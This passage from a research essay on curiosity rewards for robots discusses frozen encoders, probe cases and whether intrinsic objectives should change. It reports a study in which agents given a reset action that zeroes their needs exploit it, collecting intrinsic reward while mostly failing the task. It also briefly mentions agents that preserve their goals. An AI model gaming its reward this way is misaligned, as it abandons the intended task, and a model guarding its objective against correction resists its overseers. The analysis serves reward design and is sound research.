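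The number of steps to a goal depends on what counts as reaching it. If the goal is a position in a building, a robot can reach it in a few dozen steps. If the goal is a complete image that includes a particular frame of random static on a 100-pixel black-and-white screen, the robot would have to wait about 10^30 frames on average for that frame to appear. The environment determines these distances only after someone has chosen which differences between observations to ignore, and an agent without access to the true state makes that choice with an encoder.

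The designer can store a fixed set of probe cases, which are recorded events paired with the reward each should earn given a stated amount of training data. After every encoder update, the designer trains a new forward model on the same data and adjusts the weights on the features until the probe cases earn their intended rewards. In the earlier example, the update halved the door feature and tripled the lamp feature, so multiplying the door's squared error by 4 and the lamp's by 1/9 restores both rewards.

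Two probes are enough there because the embedding has two features. With 288 features, two probes leave most of the weights undetermined, so an event unlike either probe could receive almost any reward. Like Hibbard's descriptions, probes give examples that the new representation has to match, and they can fail in the same way. If the new encoder no longer represents the door, no choice of weights can make the reward depend on it. The mismatch would at least alert the designer, whereas without probes the robot's reward for the door would disappear with no warning.

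For a robot that keeps the same camera, the most practical combination seems to be a frozen reference encoder and a set of probe cases to test it. The encoder gives every event a defined reward. The probes can show which important events the encoder misses before anyone relies on it, although neither the encoder nor the probes can show what the designer forgot to include.

### Whether curiosity should stay fixed

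Another objection is that a curiosity objective should change as the agent's understanding grows. A robot with no concept of a latch cannot wonder whether a door is latched. Once it has the concept, it can, and an objective that ignores this new question makes it a worse explorer. People's interests also change as they learn, and few would want to keep the ones they had at age four. Hibbard likewise expects human agents to keep learning their models and changing how their motives attach to them.

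The translated reward supports this objection, since it kept the robot's old interest in the door and gave the robot a reason to avoid the lamp. The warning about agents that preserve their goals also supports it, because a robot that protected its first objective would be protecting one formed when it knew the least.

But the objection justifies only changes that come from learning something. If the robot discovers the latch, that discovery explains why the lamp now deserves attention. An update that triples the lamp feature also makes the robot prefer the lamp, but this preference is an accident of training, since the robot has learned nothing new. An objective that allows the first change and excludes the second would have to be fixed at a higher level, for instance by always rewarding information gain while letting the agent add hypotheses. Even then, the reward depends on how the agent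 adds them, as the lever calculation showed.

The objection also makes progress harder to judge. If the robot's interests have moved from doors to carpets, the designer cannot use its reward to tell whether that was an improvement, because the new objective gives more reward for carpets. The designer needs an outside measure, such as how many rooms the robot has entered or how quickly it can learn a task in them.

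### A fixed formula with a new action

Even if a designer manages to fix both the features and the formula, the robot's behaviour can still change when its options change. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example with a reward that contains no learned features.

The reward depends on four "needs" between 0 and 1, each tied to an event in a simple grid world: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or box. An event lowers its need, and a need may refill over time. If h_k is the level of need k and w_k is its weight, the agent has a total drive

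V = Σ w_k h_k²

and its intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Metoyer used an automated search over the weights, the size of each reduction and the refill rates to find values that helped agents learn two tasks. The search and the checks on its best candidates took 1,560 training runs.

The selected reward also helped on a third task, which the search had not used. Metoyer scored agents by their success rate averaged over training. Over 20 runs each, agents scored 0.457 with the selected reward, 0.064 with a simple novelty reward and 0.004 with the task reward alone. Agents with an older, hand-designed reward that used events specific to the task scored 0.768.

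Metoyer then trained new agents with the selected reward on one of the original tasks, which involves a key and a locked door. Half of the agents had an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Agents without this action scored 0.829 on average and solved the task in all 20 runs, while agents with it scored 0.136 and solved the task in 4 of 20. Agents trained with only the task reward had scored 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so the selected reward appeared to be worse than no intrinsic reward when agents could reset their needs.

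Much of this follows from how the reward is calculated. Every need starts at 0.5, so V starts at about 0.64, and the total reward for an episode cannot exceed that. Pressing the reset once gives the agent all the remaining drive as reward. Three of the four needs never refill, so after a press, picking up the key or opening the door earns no further intrinsic reward. Agents with the reset mostly failed the task but averaged 0.637 intrinsic reward per episode, slightly more than the 0.592 for agents without it.

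Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would. Their choices stayed much more random than those of agents without the reset, which suggests they had never learned a definite way to reach the goal. Metoyer tested only one reward and one task with the reset, and trained the agents from scratch, so the result does not show what an already competent agent would do if someone added the action later.

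Metoyer recommends that designers select a reward in environments that include foreseeable exploits. The same applies to testing a frozen encoder. A designer who tested the encoder in a building with no remote control would have no evidence of what the robot would do after someone left a remote control in the lobby.
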